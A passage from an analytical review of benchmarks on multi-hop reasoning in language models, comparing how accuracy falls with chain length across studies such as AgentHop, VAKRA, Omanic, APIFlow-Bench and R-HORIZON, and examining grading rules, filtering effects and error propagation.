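| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 56% | 73% | 70% |

When a question has one target paper, the extra citation lowers each model's accuracy by 16 to 20 percentage points. With two target papers, the drop is 2 to 8 points, but only 47 questions have two targets at depth 2, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.3 codex's accuracy on them is about 68% to 90%. The results for all 19 models also show a decline. Of the easiest questions, which have one target at depth 1, 59% were answered correctly by at least 13 models, compared with 21% of those with two targets at depth 2.

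Combining two papers isn't always harder than reading one. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, did as well on two directly cited papers as on one, but much worse when the route to a single paper was longer. This may partly reflect how Park and colleagues chose the questions. They showed the target papers to three models and removed 434 questions on which the models could not settle on the reference answer. A model can answer most of the remaining questions once it has the right papers, so the effect of depth comes largely from the longer search.

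Several features of AgentHop make it harder to tell how much accuracy falls with each added hop. Guessing alone earns 25%, and some models can answer from their training without following the hops. GPT-5.3 codex answered 49% of the questions correctly without any tools. Longer routes also use more of a fixed budget of tokens, turns and tool calls, and Park and colleagues count a run that exhausts the budget as wrong. DeepSeek-chat exhausted its budget on about 14% of questions, so some of its lost accuracy at depth 2 may come from unfinished searches rather than wrong conclusions.

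*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the papers with APIs, which are functions that a program can call to get data. The output of one call supplies an input to the next, and the model has to pick the right functions from a list that averages 116 per subject area. The multi-hop part of the test has 869 questions of two to five hops.

To grade a model, a program reruns its calls and checks whether the results contain all the information that the reference calls return. A model judge decides unclear cases and assesses the final answer only after this check. A model that guesses the right answer without retrieving the evidence therefore scores zero, whereas AgentHop gives it full credit.

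The strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 70% on questions that need a single call and 52% on multi-hop questions. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 60% to 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 50% to 38%. The lowest multi-hop score was 13%, from a model that got 49% on single-call questions. Naik and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-5.5 loses more than half its accuracy as the chains lengthen.

That claim probably rests on very few long questions. The 869 multi-hop questions need 2.04 calls on average, so if each hop takes one call and every question has at least two hops, fewer than 40 can have three or more. The comparison between single calls and multi-hop questions uses far more data, but the two groups contain different questions. Naik and colleagues put the questions they could link into chains in the multi-hop set and used the rest for the single-call test.

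Some models also seem to stop too early. Llama 3.3 70B made an average of 1.13 calls per multi-hop question, so it can't have attempted both hops on most of them. GPT-5.5 made 5.19, more than the reference solutions need. Naik and colleagues checked 790 of the questions to see whether the model passed the right value from one call to the next. GPT-5.5 did so on 60% and Llama 3.3 70B on 8%. For a model like Llama, much of the drop in accuracy after one hop comes from not attempting the second.

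### Correct answers and correct chains

Models can also take more hops than a question requires, which was the most common problem Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) found in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. They gave questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue to six models and analysed 1,080 of the responses by hand. For each response, they compared the number of hops in the written reasoning with the number the question requires, counting a hop each time the model drew evidence from a new document.

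The most quoted curve from Yadav and colleagues is also the steepest in this group of studies. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the share of responses with a fully correct chain falls from 53% on two-hop questions to 16% on three-hop questions and 9% on four-hop questions. They call this share accuracy, but the model must take exactly the required number of hops and get each one right, so a response that reaches the correct answer after consulting one unnecessary document doesn't count.

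The fall in correct answers could be much smaller. Yadav and colleagues report mixed evidence on this. Across the three benchmarks, they found that correct answers came almost entirely from fully correct chains. But on MuSiQue, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately with far fewer correct chains, and on HotpotQA, models often took more hops than they needed while answering most questions correctly.

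Yadav and colleagues sort responses with too many hops into two categories:

- In "early irrelevance", the model takes unnecessary hops before or between the required ones, and may not complete the required ones properly.
- In "trailing irrelevance", the model completes the required hops and then keeps going.

Early irrelevance accompanied wrong answers more often than irrelevant hops at the end did, which makes sense because a model that adds hops at the end has already found the information it needs. At four hops, 73% of the responses from one 7B model showed early irrelevance, as did 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate model in the study. The other categories cover chains that are too short, chains of the right length with a wrong hop, and misreadings of the question.

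The fall was probably measured on a small sample. The percentages 53, 16 and 9 match 16 out of 30, 3 out of 19 and 1 out of 11, which add up to 60 questions. The published rates of overthinking on MuSiQue also fit a sample of 60, so the curve probably comes from MuSiQue alone, with about 11 questions at the last point. Performance was steadier in larger models. Yadav and colleagues single out the 70B version of the same model and, for questions of up to three hops, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

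Even small models did well on some four-document questions. On comparisons that need a bridge on each side, mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, every model got between 94% and 100% of the chains fully correct, far above the 9% on other questions that also connect four documents. One example asks whether the directors of two named films come from the same country. The model has to find both directors and then both nationalities, but because the question names the two films, it can follow two short, separate chains instead of one long one.

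### Tests where accuracy barely falls

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy on chemistry questions stayed almost level as the number of hops rose from one to four. A program extracted facts from recent papers and linked them into chains, which language models turned into 971 questions, roughly 240 at each length. The researchers tested 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted it.

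When the models received the source passages, accuracy was slightly lower on two-hop questions than on single-hop ones, then stayed roughly constant up to four hops. Overall scores with the passages ranged from 63% to 84%, high enough for a further decline to show. The models that reason before answering wrote more as the number of hops increased. When the models had to answer from memory, overall scores dropped to between 32% and 48%, and accuracy fell as the number of hops increased.

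The curve may be level partly because of how Khodadad and colleagues built the benchmark. They removed every question that all the models got wrong, to get rid of ambiguous ones. If errors do compound, all the models are most likely to get the longest questions wrong, so the filter would remove more of those and flatten the curve. The questions also include extra clues. One asks for a process that uses a substance made from carbon dioxide, and adds that this substance is the simplest carboxylic acid, kills bacteria and works as a preservative. A model that recognizes formic acid from that description doesn't need the link to carbon dioxide.

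Chains can get much longer than four hops without any visible decline. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, on chains of simple rules. A prompt might list "if A then B" and "if B then C", add that A holds, and ask whether C is true, with random strings in place of the letters. The model replies True, False or Indeterminate, and a program checks the last of these words in the reply. The test has three phases:

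1. The chain grows from 1 step to 128, doubling each time, with nothing else in the prompt.
2. The chain stays at four steps, and Islam and colleagues add between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules.
3. The chain has five steps, and the prompt includes a premise that contradicts one of its intermediate results. The expected answer is Indeterminate.

In the first phase, most models stayed at or close to 100% up to 128 steps. A model that needed every step and had a 99% chance of getting each one right would have scored 28% at that length. In the second phase, irrelevant rules lowered the scores of only some models, mainly when there were many such rules. In the third, models trained only to follow instructions scored close to zero, including those with 24 and 27 billion parameters. Models trained to reason did better but remained unreliable. Moving the contradiction from before the chain to after it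 raised the scores of some reasoning models and lowered those of others.

Near-perfect accuracy in the first phase may not show that the model follows the chain of rules, because the correct answer to every question in the first two phases is True. A model could score 100% by answering True whenever it sees a list of matching rules. That shortcut would also explain the sharp drop in the third phase, but a model that follows every step and ignores the contradiction would fail in the same way. Adding chains with a missing link, so that the answer is sometimes Indeterminate, would distinguish the two explanations.

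Each length has only 20 trials, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84%. For the smaller models, Islam and colleagues stopped a phase once accuracy dropped below 95%, so a model that did so at 32 steps has no score at 128. They also left out trials in which the prompt or the reply exceeded a length limit. This is reasonable for separating logic from hardware limits, but it could inflate the score of a reasoning model that writes until it runs out of space.

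The third phase provides little evidence about how accuracy changes with the number of hops, because its chain is always five steps long. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt doesn't tell the model to answer Indeterminate when the premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so True is also a valid answer. The low scores show that instruction-trained models rarely flag a contradiction unprompted.

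### Why some curves fall and others stay level

In the table below, the data-room rows show averages over the six models, and the AgentHop and VAKRA rows show the range across models.

| Test | Models | Questions | Marking rule | Result by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez, clean | 6 | 41, three runs each | Containment match | 100% at 2 hops, 92% at 3, 84% at 4, 66% at 5 |
| Sánchez, buried | 6 | 41, three runs each | Containment match | 97% at 2 hops, 80% at 3, 70% at 4, 57% at 5 |
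| Park and colleagues, one target paper | 3 | 568 | Multiple choice | 72–94% at depth 1, 54–78% at depth 2 |
| Naik and colleagues | 10 | 1,597 single-call, 869 multi-hop | Calls run again, then model judge | 47–70% with one call, 13–52% with 2 to 5 hops |
| Yadav and colleagues | 1 | Probably about 60 | Fully correct chain, judged by people | 53% at 2 hops, 16% at 3, 9% at 4 |
| Khodadad and colleagues, passages given | 13 | 971 | Exact match, then model judge | Slightly lower after 1 hop, then level to 4 |
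| Khodadad and colleagues, no passages | 13 | 971 | Exact match, then model judge | Declines from 1 hop to 4 |
| Islam and colleagues, rules only | 16 | 20 per length | Last label in the reply | Near 100% from 1 step to 128 for most models |

Accuracy falls most clearly with more hops when the model has to find the next fact itself. The chemistry study keeps the questions, models and marking the same, and accuracy falls with more hops only when the passages are missing. This is the best-controlled comparison here, although its curves come from older models and a filtered set of questions. Wan and colleagues' chain-of-thought scores in short contexts fit the same pattern, barely falling between one hop and four. AgentHop, VAKRA and the buried data room all make the model search or choose among tools, and in all three, models do worse on questions with more hops.

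Search can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the clean data room falls by a third between two hops and five. Models there still had to open files, but far fewer of them were irrelevant. Each hop was harder than matching "if A then B" with "if B then C". Several questions depend on which version of a mandate was in force on a given date, or on whether two differently named companies are the same. At least one five-hop question requires the model to add up the firm's total exposure to one issuer, excluding some positions. Errors on hops like these are common enough to show up after four or five, while a model may apply a simple rule hundreds of times before making a mistake.

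Even simple steps eventually fail when the answer depends on every one of them. This happened in Hou and colleagues' letter-shifting and arithmetic tasks, which also gave the model everything it needed. One wrong letter or digit makes the whole output wrong in those tasks, whereas the logic test asks for one word that is always True until the third phase. A flat accuracy curve is good evidence against compounding only if a mistake along the way would have made the answer wrong.

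## Are errors passed from hop to hop, or are later hops simply harder?

Accuracy can fall on longer chains for two reasons. A model may make an early mistake and carry it forward, or the later hops may be hard even for a model that has got every earlier hop right. A final score doesn't separate these two causes.

*HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence one hop at a time, and gives an example of a mistake carried forward. To answer one four-hop MuSiQue question, the system had to find California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento, and Rio Linda, in that order. It found California but then chose Francis J. Banfield, a plausible answer that the evidence didn't support. Each answer shaped the next search, so the third hop led to New York City and the fourth to New Jersey. Both answers fit the evidence the system had gathered after choosing the wrong person.

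Some systems cannot correct a wrong answer from an earlier hop. *GRASP* (2026) gives each sub-question to a separate agent, along with the answers to the sub-questions it depends on. An agent can repeat its own search, but once it commits to an answer, no later agent can revise it.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, define the root cause of a failure as the first hop that goes wrong even though all its inputs are right. In the Banfield case, that is the second hop. But the system might have got the third and fourth hops wrong even if it had found Brannan. Asking those sub-questions again with the right earlier answers filled in would show whether it still fails.

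### Asking each hop twice

Gu and colleagues ran this experiment on the 967 four-hop questions in Omanic. They asked each sub-question twice, once with the correct answers to the earlier sub-questions and once with the model's own answers. Errors made with the correct answers come from the hop itself, and any extra errors made with the model's own answers come from earlier mistakes.

When models answered directly, their average error rate on the fourth hop was 33.0% when given their own earlier answers and 28.3% when given the correct ones. The difference is only 4.7 points, so about six in seven of the errors would have occurred anyway. Chain of thought lowered the error rate at every hop but didn't close the gap. The comparison leaves out hops that need no earlier answer, such as the committee calculation in the "Candida" question.

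The gap is smaller than we would expect from the number of wrong inputs. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Max got about 14% of the third sub-questions wrong when answering directly. If each mistake had left the model guessing among four options at the fourth hop, these mistakes alone would have raised its error rate there by about 6.5 points.

Multiple choice probably explains why the damage was smaller. In the "Candida" question, the model has to find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, and the options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. A model that miscounts the committees as 34 will look for a party founded in 1934 and still pick Fine Gael, founded in 1933, because none of the other options is close. Without options, the same mistake could easily lead to a wrong answer, so the 4.7 points may understate how far errors spread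 when models answer freely.

### Why is the fourth hop so hard?

Even with correct inputs, GPT-5.4 was less accurate on the fourth hop than on the first three. Answering directly, it got each of the first three sub-questions right 85% to 87% of the time, but the fourth only 66% of the time. With chain of thought, it got 93% to 96% on each of the first three and 80% on the fourth. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to a bottleneck in combining several intermediate facts, and conclude that reasoning is inherently more fragile at later hops.

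Their data can't show that, because the last sub-questions also differ from the others in content. To build a question, the team started from a two-hop MuSiQue question and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write further sub-questions based on facts from Wikidata. They arranged the four hops in one of three structures. In the "Candida" structure, the last hop needs the answers to both the second and the third. A model given "Ireland" and "35" still has to subtract 35 from 1968 and recall which party dates from 1933, which is more work than naming the author of a play. To separate the effect of position from that of content, researchers would have to put the same sub-question at different places in the chain.

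The team's filtering may also have made the last hops harder. They gave their machine-written questions to four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and removed the 3,415 questions that at least two of the models answered correctly. The full question has the same answer options as its last sub-question, so a small model can sometimes pick the right one without working through the earlier hops. This is more likely when the last hop is easy, whereas an easy first hop doesn't help it choose. The filter should therefore remove questions with easy last hops more often than questions with easy first hops.

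It isn't clear whether the 967 evaluation questions went through this filter. Gu and colleagues describe it as a step in producing their 10,296 training questions. The evaluation questions came from 1,172 candidates that ten students checked and corrected over about 300 hours. Qwen3-8B, one of the filtering models, scored 26% on the final 967 when answering directly, about what guessing would give. This could be a result of filtering, or the questions could be too hard for a model of that size. Llama 3 8B, which wasn't one of the filtering models, scored 25%. Step accuracies for the discarded questions would show how much the filter mattered, but the paper doesn't include them.

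A separate measurement also suggests that later hops are harder for small models even when the inputs are right. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the full question and the correct answers to all the earlier hops, then measured the entropy of its answers, meaning how widely it spread its probability over the options. When the model answered directly, its entropy rose along the chain, although it had more correct information at each hop. After training on the 10,296 questions, its entropy fell along the chain instead. So training on similar questions can reduce the extra difficulty.

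### Right on every hop, wrong on the question

A model can also get the full question wrong even when it gets every sub-question right. Gu and colleagues found that when models answered all four sub-questions correctly, their direct answers to the full question were correct only about 60% of the time. Each full question had four options, so if the models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they solved only about 47% of these questions.

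The model had answered each of the four steps correctly when asked separately, so neither a missing fact nor an inherited error can explain these failures. The full question requires it to identify the sub-questions, put them in order, and hold the intermediate answers without writing them down. It also has no options to choose from until the last hop, and "Bernard Shaw" is easier to pick from a list of four authors than to recall unprompted.

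Chain of thought helped most on these questions, raising accuracy by 21.9 points. The gain shrank as the number of wrong sub-questions grew, and with three wrong it disappeared (−0.7 points). Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor": chain of thought helps a model combine facts it can already recall, but can't supply missing ones.

### Does the product of Omanic's hops match the full score?

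Gu and colleagues publish the accuracy of each hop but don't calculate the independence baseline. Multiplying their four step accuracies gives the products in this table.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Product of the four (calculated) | Full question (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 86% | 87% | 85% | 66% | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 91% | 88% | 87% | 68% | 48% | 55% |
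| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89% | 87% | 86% | 66% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max, direct | 88% | 85% | 86% | 67% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 66% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94% | 96% | 92% | 78% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Max, chain of thought | 92% | 93% | 91% | 78% | 61% | 72% |

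The observed score is above the product in all eight rows, though by less than a point for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering directly. There are three problems with concluding from this that errors compound less than independence predicts.

The most obvious is guessing. Suppose GPT-5.4, using chain of thought, guesses whenever it gets a hop wrong. A quarter of its guesses will be right, which raises the baseline from 66% to 75%, above the observed 71%. But the sub-questions also have four options, so some of the correct hops were lucky guesses that the model couldn't have made at the earlier hops of the full question. If we remove the lucky guesses from every hop and then allow one guess at the end, the baseline is 68%. Whether the observed score is above or below the baseline therefore depends on how we treat guessing. The effect is larger for a weak model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracies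 on the four steps with chain of thought multiply to 4%, but it scored 32% on the full questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A model's errors on different hops may also fall on the same questions. GPT-5.4 would get every hop right on 80% of questions if its errors overlapped as much as possible, and on 62% if they never overlapped. Its observed score lies between the two, so it is weak evidence of how much the errors overlap. The share of questions on which a model got all four hops right would settle this, but the paper doesn't give it for each model.

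Finally, the step accuracies probably include inherited errors. The paper says that each sub-question "incorporates answers from preceding steps" but doesn't say whether these are the correct answers or the model's own. When answering directly, the four models have an average error rate of 33.0% on the fourth hop. This matches the figure for models using their own answers, which suggests that the step accuracies come from that condition. If so, the product of the step accuracies counts some mistakes twice and is too low. If correct inputs would raise GPT-5.4's fourth-hop accuracy by the same 4.7 points with chain of thought, the product would be 70%, almost exactly the observed score. Sampling error is also about 3 points either way on 967 questions. Omanic's results are compatible with independent errors, but also with many other explanations.

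### Twenty steps with software tools

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the API-tools company Postman, makes the same comparison on much longer chains. Each task starts with something broken. In one, a nightly data download has failed because an access token expired, and the agent must refresh the token, fetch the latest reading and report its value and reference number. The benchmark links up to 20 such subtasks in simulated environments and also tests each subtask on its own. The team ran 19 models five times on every task, for more than 44,000 runs in total.

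The models completed 92.9% of the single subtasks and 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains. For each model and world, Wan, Nourian and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the separate subtasks to estimate how often a chain would succeed if errors were independent. At two subtasks, the estimated and actual rates were both about 84%. At 20 subtasks, the estimate was 41.4%, 33 points below the actual rate. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which would give 35% for a chain of 20 under the same assumption, but it scored 72.7%.

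They suggest two reasons. First, the marking doesn't check every subtask. A program checks the final answer, the final state of the simulated system, and any earlier results that the rest of the task depends on. The worlds have few such dependencies by design, so a model can often skip parts of the chain. Half of the successful 20-subtask runs took 14 tool calls or fewer, less than one per subtask. Second, a model that handles the early part of a world well tends to handle the later part well too, so its failures tend to occur in the same runs.

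The study doesn't measure how much each reason contributes, but selective marking could account for a lot. For 20 independent subtasks to give 41%, each must succeed about 95.7% of the time. At that rate, seven independent subtasks would give 74%. A chain that required only seven of its 20 subtasks would therefore match the result even if the subtasks' outcomes were uncorrelated. APIFlow-Bench is good evidence that nominal length is a poor guide to difficulty, but much weaker evidence about chains in which every step counts.

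The failures also seem to come more from a few hard final answers than from small mistakes adding up. Of the 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 left the simulated system in the correct state and failed only because the final answer was wrong, incomplete or missing. Two of the nine worlds accounted for 167 of those 169 runs. In the other seven worlds, the models completed 92.5% of the 20-subtask chains, about the same as their success rate on single subtasks.

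Those nine worlds exclude two in which no model completed a 20-subtask chain. Wan, Nourian and colleagues show that these chains have solutions, but the marking program checks some intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. They don't determine whether the failures come from these unstated requirements or from the models' limits. Including the two worlds lowers the success rate on 20-subtask chains from 74.4% to 60.9%. As with the chemistry questions, dropping worlds that every model fails can make compounding look milder, and these two have some of the strictest checks on intermediate steps. If the baseline for the two excluded worlds is similar, the remaining gap might be closer to 20 points than 33.

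### Maths problems where every answer counts

*R-HORIZON* (2025) finds the opposite. It links maths problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before. The model must solve the whole chain in one response and gets credit only if every answer is right. In one chain, the first problem is about a game of removing tokens from a stack, and its answer is 809. The next is about a woman's morning walk, which takes 4 hours in the original text. The new version replaces the 4 with the first answer minus 805.

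The benchmark's baseline is the product of the model's success rates on the individual problems. Scores fall below this baseline, and the gap widens as chains get longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. The table below uses a rougher version of the paper's baseline, the single-problem accuracy raised to the power of the number of problems.

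| Model and problems | Single problem | Chain length | Baseline (calculated) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

In the third row, the same model was within 3 points of the baseline on one year's competition and 38 points below it on the next year's, although it solved the single problems almost equally well in both years. Each AIME set has only 30 chains, which reuse 28 problems, so a few awkward combinations can change the result a lot.

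Inherited errors can't push an all-or-nothing score below the baseline, so the later problems must have become harder for models that had made no mistakes so far, or the models must not have reached them. Both seem to have happened. Errors on individual problems rose quickly as chains got longer, and models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. Even DeepSeek-R1 used more of its reasoning on the early problems than on the later ones.

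The team also tested R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on MATH500 problems placed one after another without links. Accuracy still fell below the baseline, so having several problems to solve in one response is enough to lower it. Linking the problems lowered accuracy further. The extra arithmetic that connects one problem to the next caused only a small share of the errors, so it isn't clear why linking had such a large effect.

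DeepSeek-R1 and a larger distilled model, R1-Qwen-32B, were also sensitive to whether the hard or the easy problems came first. The team suspects that putting hard problems first helps because models spend more of their reasoning on whatever comes first. The small R1-Qwen-7B showed no clear benefit from this order. This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of position than anything in Omanic, and it suggests that some of the difficulty of later steps comes from their position.

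The clearest difference between *R-HORIZON* and APIFlow-Bench is in scoring. *R-HORIZON* requires every answer to be correct, while APIFlow-Bench requires only the final result and the steps it depends on. The tasks also differ, because an agent in APIFlow-Bench gets an error message when a call fails and can try again, while a model solving a chain of maths problems gets no feedback and can correct a mistake only if it notices it. *R-HORIZON* found that models mostly rechecked the problem they were working on and seldom looked back at earlier ones.

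### Can a model recover from an early mistake?

*R-HORIZON* also shows that a wrong answer early in the chain doesn't always lead to a wrong answer at the end. Models got the last problem right far more often than they got every problem right, even though the last problem is supposed to be unsolvable without the earlier answers. The team suspects that the models had seen the original problems in training. A model that remembers the problem about the walk may fill in 4 hours whatever answer it got for the token game. In the scores, this shortcut would look like recovery from an earlier error.

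*HopPG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures more directly whether errors pass from hop to hop, using an older system built on BART, a small language model. The system answers questions about tables and short texts. For each hop, it writes a short program that selects a table cell or a piece of text, runs the program, and passes the result to the next hop. When the first program was wrong, the second program and the final answer were still right 60.2% of the time.

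Among the two-hop questions with at least one wrong program, the published error rates were 50.0% for the first program and 69.9% for the second, so both were wrong in about 20%. Roughly 70% of the second-hop errors therefore came after a correct first hop, and an earlier mistake could have caused at most the remaining 30%.

This result calls for some caution. "Wrong" here means different from the reference program that Wang, Zhou and colleagues prepared, and a different program can still return something useful. In one example, the first hop should have selected two table cells but selected the same one twice, which still gave the second hop half of what it needed. The second hop also receives the original question and its own piece of evidence, so it doesn't depend entirely on the first result. These are features of one small system and one dataset, and a chain like the Banfield one offers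 much less opportunity to recover from an early error.

Models do worse when they have to continue from their own flawed reasoning. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers to maths competition problems, cut them off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text, and had the model continue. They compared its success rate with that of starting the problem afresh. For most of the wrong answers, the first 20% was enough to lower the success rate substantially, and longer portions lowered it further. The two models tested were small, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

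The contrast with HopPG makes sense given what each system passes on. HopPG's second hop gets a single result and starts afresh, while a model continuing its own text gets a whole line of mistaken reasoning. Starting again would be the obvious remedy, but ordinary models did so only 0.5% of the time. Wang, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for abandoning a poor attempt, which raised the rate to over 30% and improved accuracy. Training can therefore correct some of the failure to recover.

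An early mistake can also make later steps less accurate even when they don't have to use the wrong answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so only new mistakes counted against the model.

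Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at the 100th turn. For models that don't reason before answering, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this "self-conditioning". They argue that a language model learns to write the most likely continuation of a text, and that after a series of mistakes this is another mistake. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the model's context reduced it.

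The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before each reply. Their accuracy at the 100th turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In their written reasoning, these models didn't refer back to their earlier totals, which may be why the errors did no harm. A model can ignore its earlier answers only if it can still see everything it needs to redo the work. An agent that has discarded the documents behind an earlier answer can't check it so easily.

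Some indirect evidence also suggests that inherited errors matter more in longer MuSiQue chains. Liu, Fu and Wu tested two methods with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, the model writes ten complete chains of thought and the most common final answer is chosen. In the other, it answers each sub-question ten times for every combination of earlier answers it has given, and a program combines the frequencies to find the most probable final answer. The hop-by-hop method had higher token F1 on two-hop questions (0.74 against 0.72) and three-hop questions (0.71 against 0.67), but lower on four-hop questions (0.50 against 0.58).

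Liu, Fu and Wu take the reversal as a sign that wrong intermediate answers become inputs to later hops, and that this does more damage in deeper chains. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with the correct intermediate answers supplied, so the pattern could also arise because four-hop questions are harder. In a related test on questions the model got wrong, the hop with the least consistent answers was the root cause 70% of the time. Short chains have only a few hops, so chance accounts for part of that figure. Still, a system could use answer consistency to choose which hop to recheck instead of restarting the whole chain.

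## What does the model gain by writing the steps out?

A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still fail the full question, as Gu and colleagues found when models answered Omanic questions directly. Chain of thought lets a model link the facts in writing. How much this helps depends on how well the model can link facts without writing them out.

### Both hops right, the whole question wrong

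Researchers call this failure the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures it on two-hop questions. Among the questions for which a model answers both sub-questions correctly, the gap is the share for which it gets the combined question wrong.

One of their tasks goes from a book title to the year its author was born, so "The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas" leads to John Boyne and then to 1971. Other tasks go from a word to the Spanish for its opposite, from a national park to the capital of its country, and from a number to double the sum of that number and 100. These are the gaps over 100 questions from each of the four tasks:

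| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but the improvement shrinks with size, and the gap was no smaller for the largest Llama 3 than for the 70-billion-parameter version. In each of the last two rows, the second model writes out its reasoning, using up to 2,000 tokens, and the first doesn't. Reasoning removed about a quarter of DeepSeek's gap and almost two thirds of OpenAI's, although o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published.

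Part of the gap may come from the prompt. In these tests, Khandelwal and Pavlick show the model ten inputs with their answers and then a new input, without stating the question. A model that sees ten book titles next to ten years could easily take the years for publication dates.

Stated questions also produce a gap, and it is larger for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four hops. By their counts, when Llama 3 8B got every sub-question right, it still got the full question wrong 41% of the time at two hops and 59% at both three and four. For the older GPT-J, the figures are 56% at two hops, 73% at three and 81% at four.

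### Answering at once

A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show that the model linked the facts needed to reach it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen Johansson's name near "United States" can answer without working out the year. They therefore left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

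Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, makes such pairings unlikely by design. "Latent" reasoning is reasoning that a model does internally, without writing it down. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and there is no reason for a text to mention the two together. Greenblatt took several precautions against memorised answers and lucky guesses:

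- Each question template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores below 5%. The same goes for the intermediate answers.
- The facts in a question have little to do with each other.
- Every hop requires the model to recall something. A phrase like "the 17th US president" wouldn't count as a hop, because it appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a model can treat it as another name for Johnson.
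- No question uses the same kind of fact twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

This decline is steeper than a constant success rate per hop would produce. At a constant rate, Gemini 3 Pro's 60% at two hops would imply 46% at three and 36% at four. The longer questions use a somewhat different mix of facts, which may explain part of the difference. But a limit on how many links a model can make before it has to answer would also produce a steeper decline.

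The best scores also relied on Greenblatt adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more text to process before answering but no new information. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% at two hops and 18% at three. It's also not certain that Gemini 3 Pro answered without reasoning, because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text.

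### Newer models make more links

Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 hand-written questions, with at least 20 attempts per model on each. Four of the questions end in the same way. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where Belgrade's airport bears the inventor's name. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to resolve first. Counting the letters as a hop, the chains have three to six hops:

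| How the question identifies Belgrade | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
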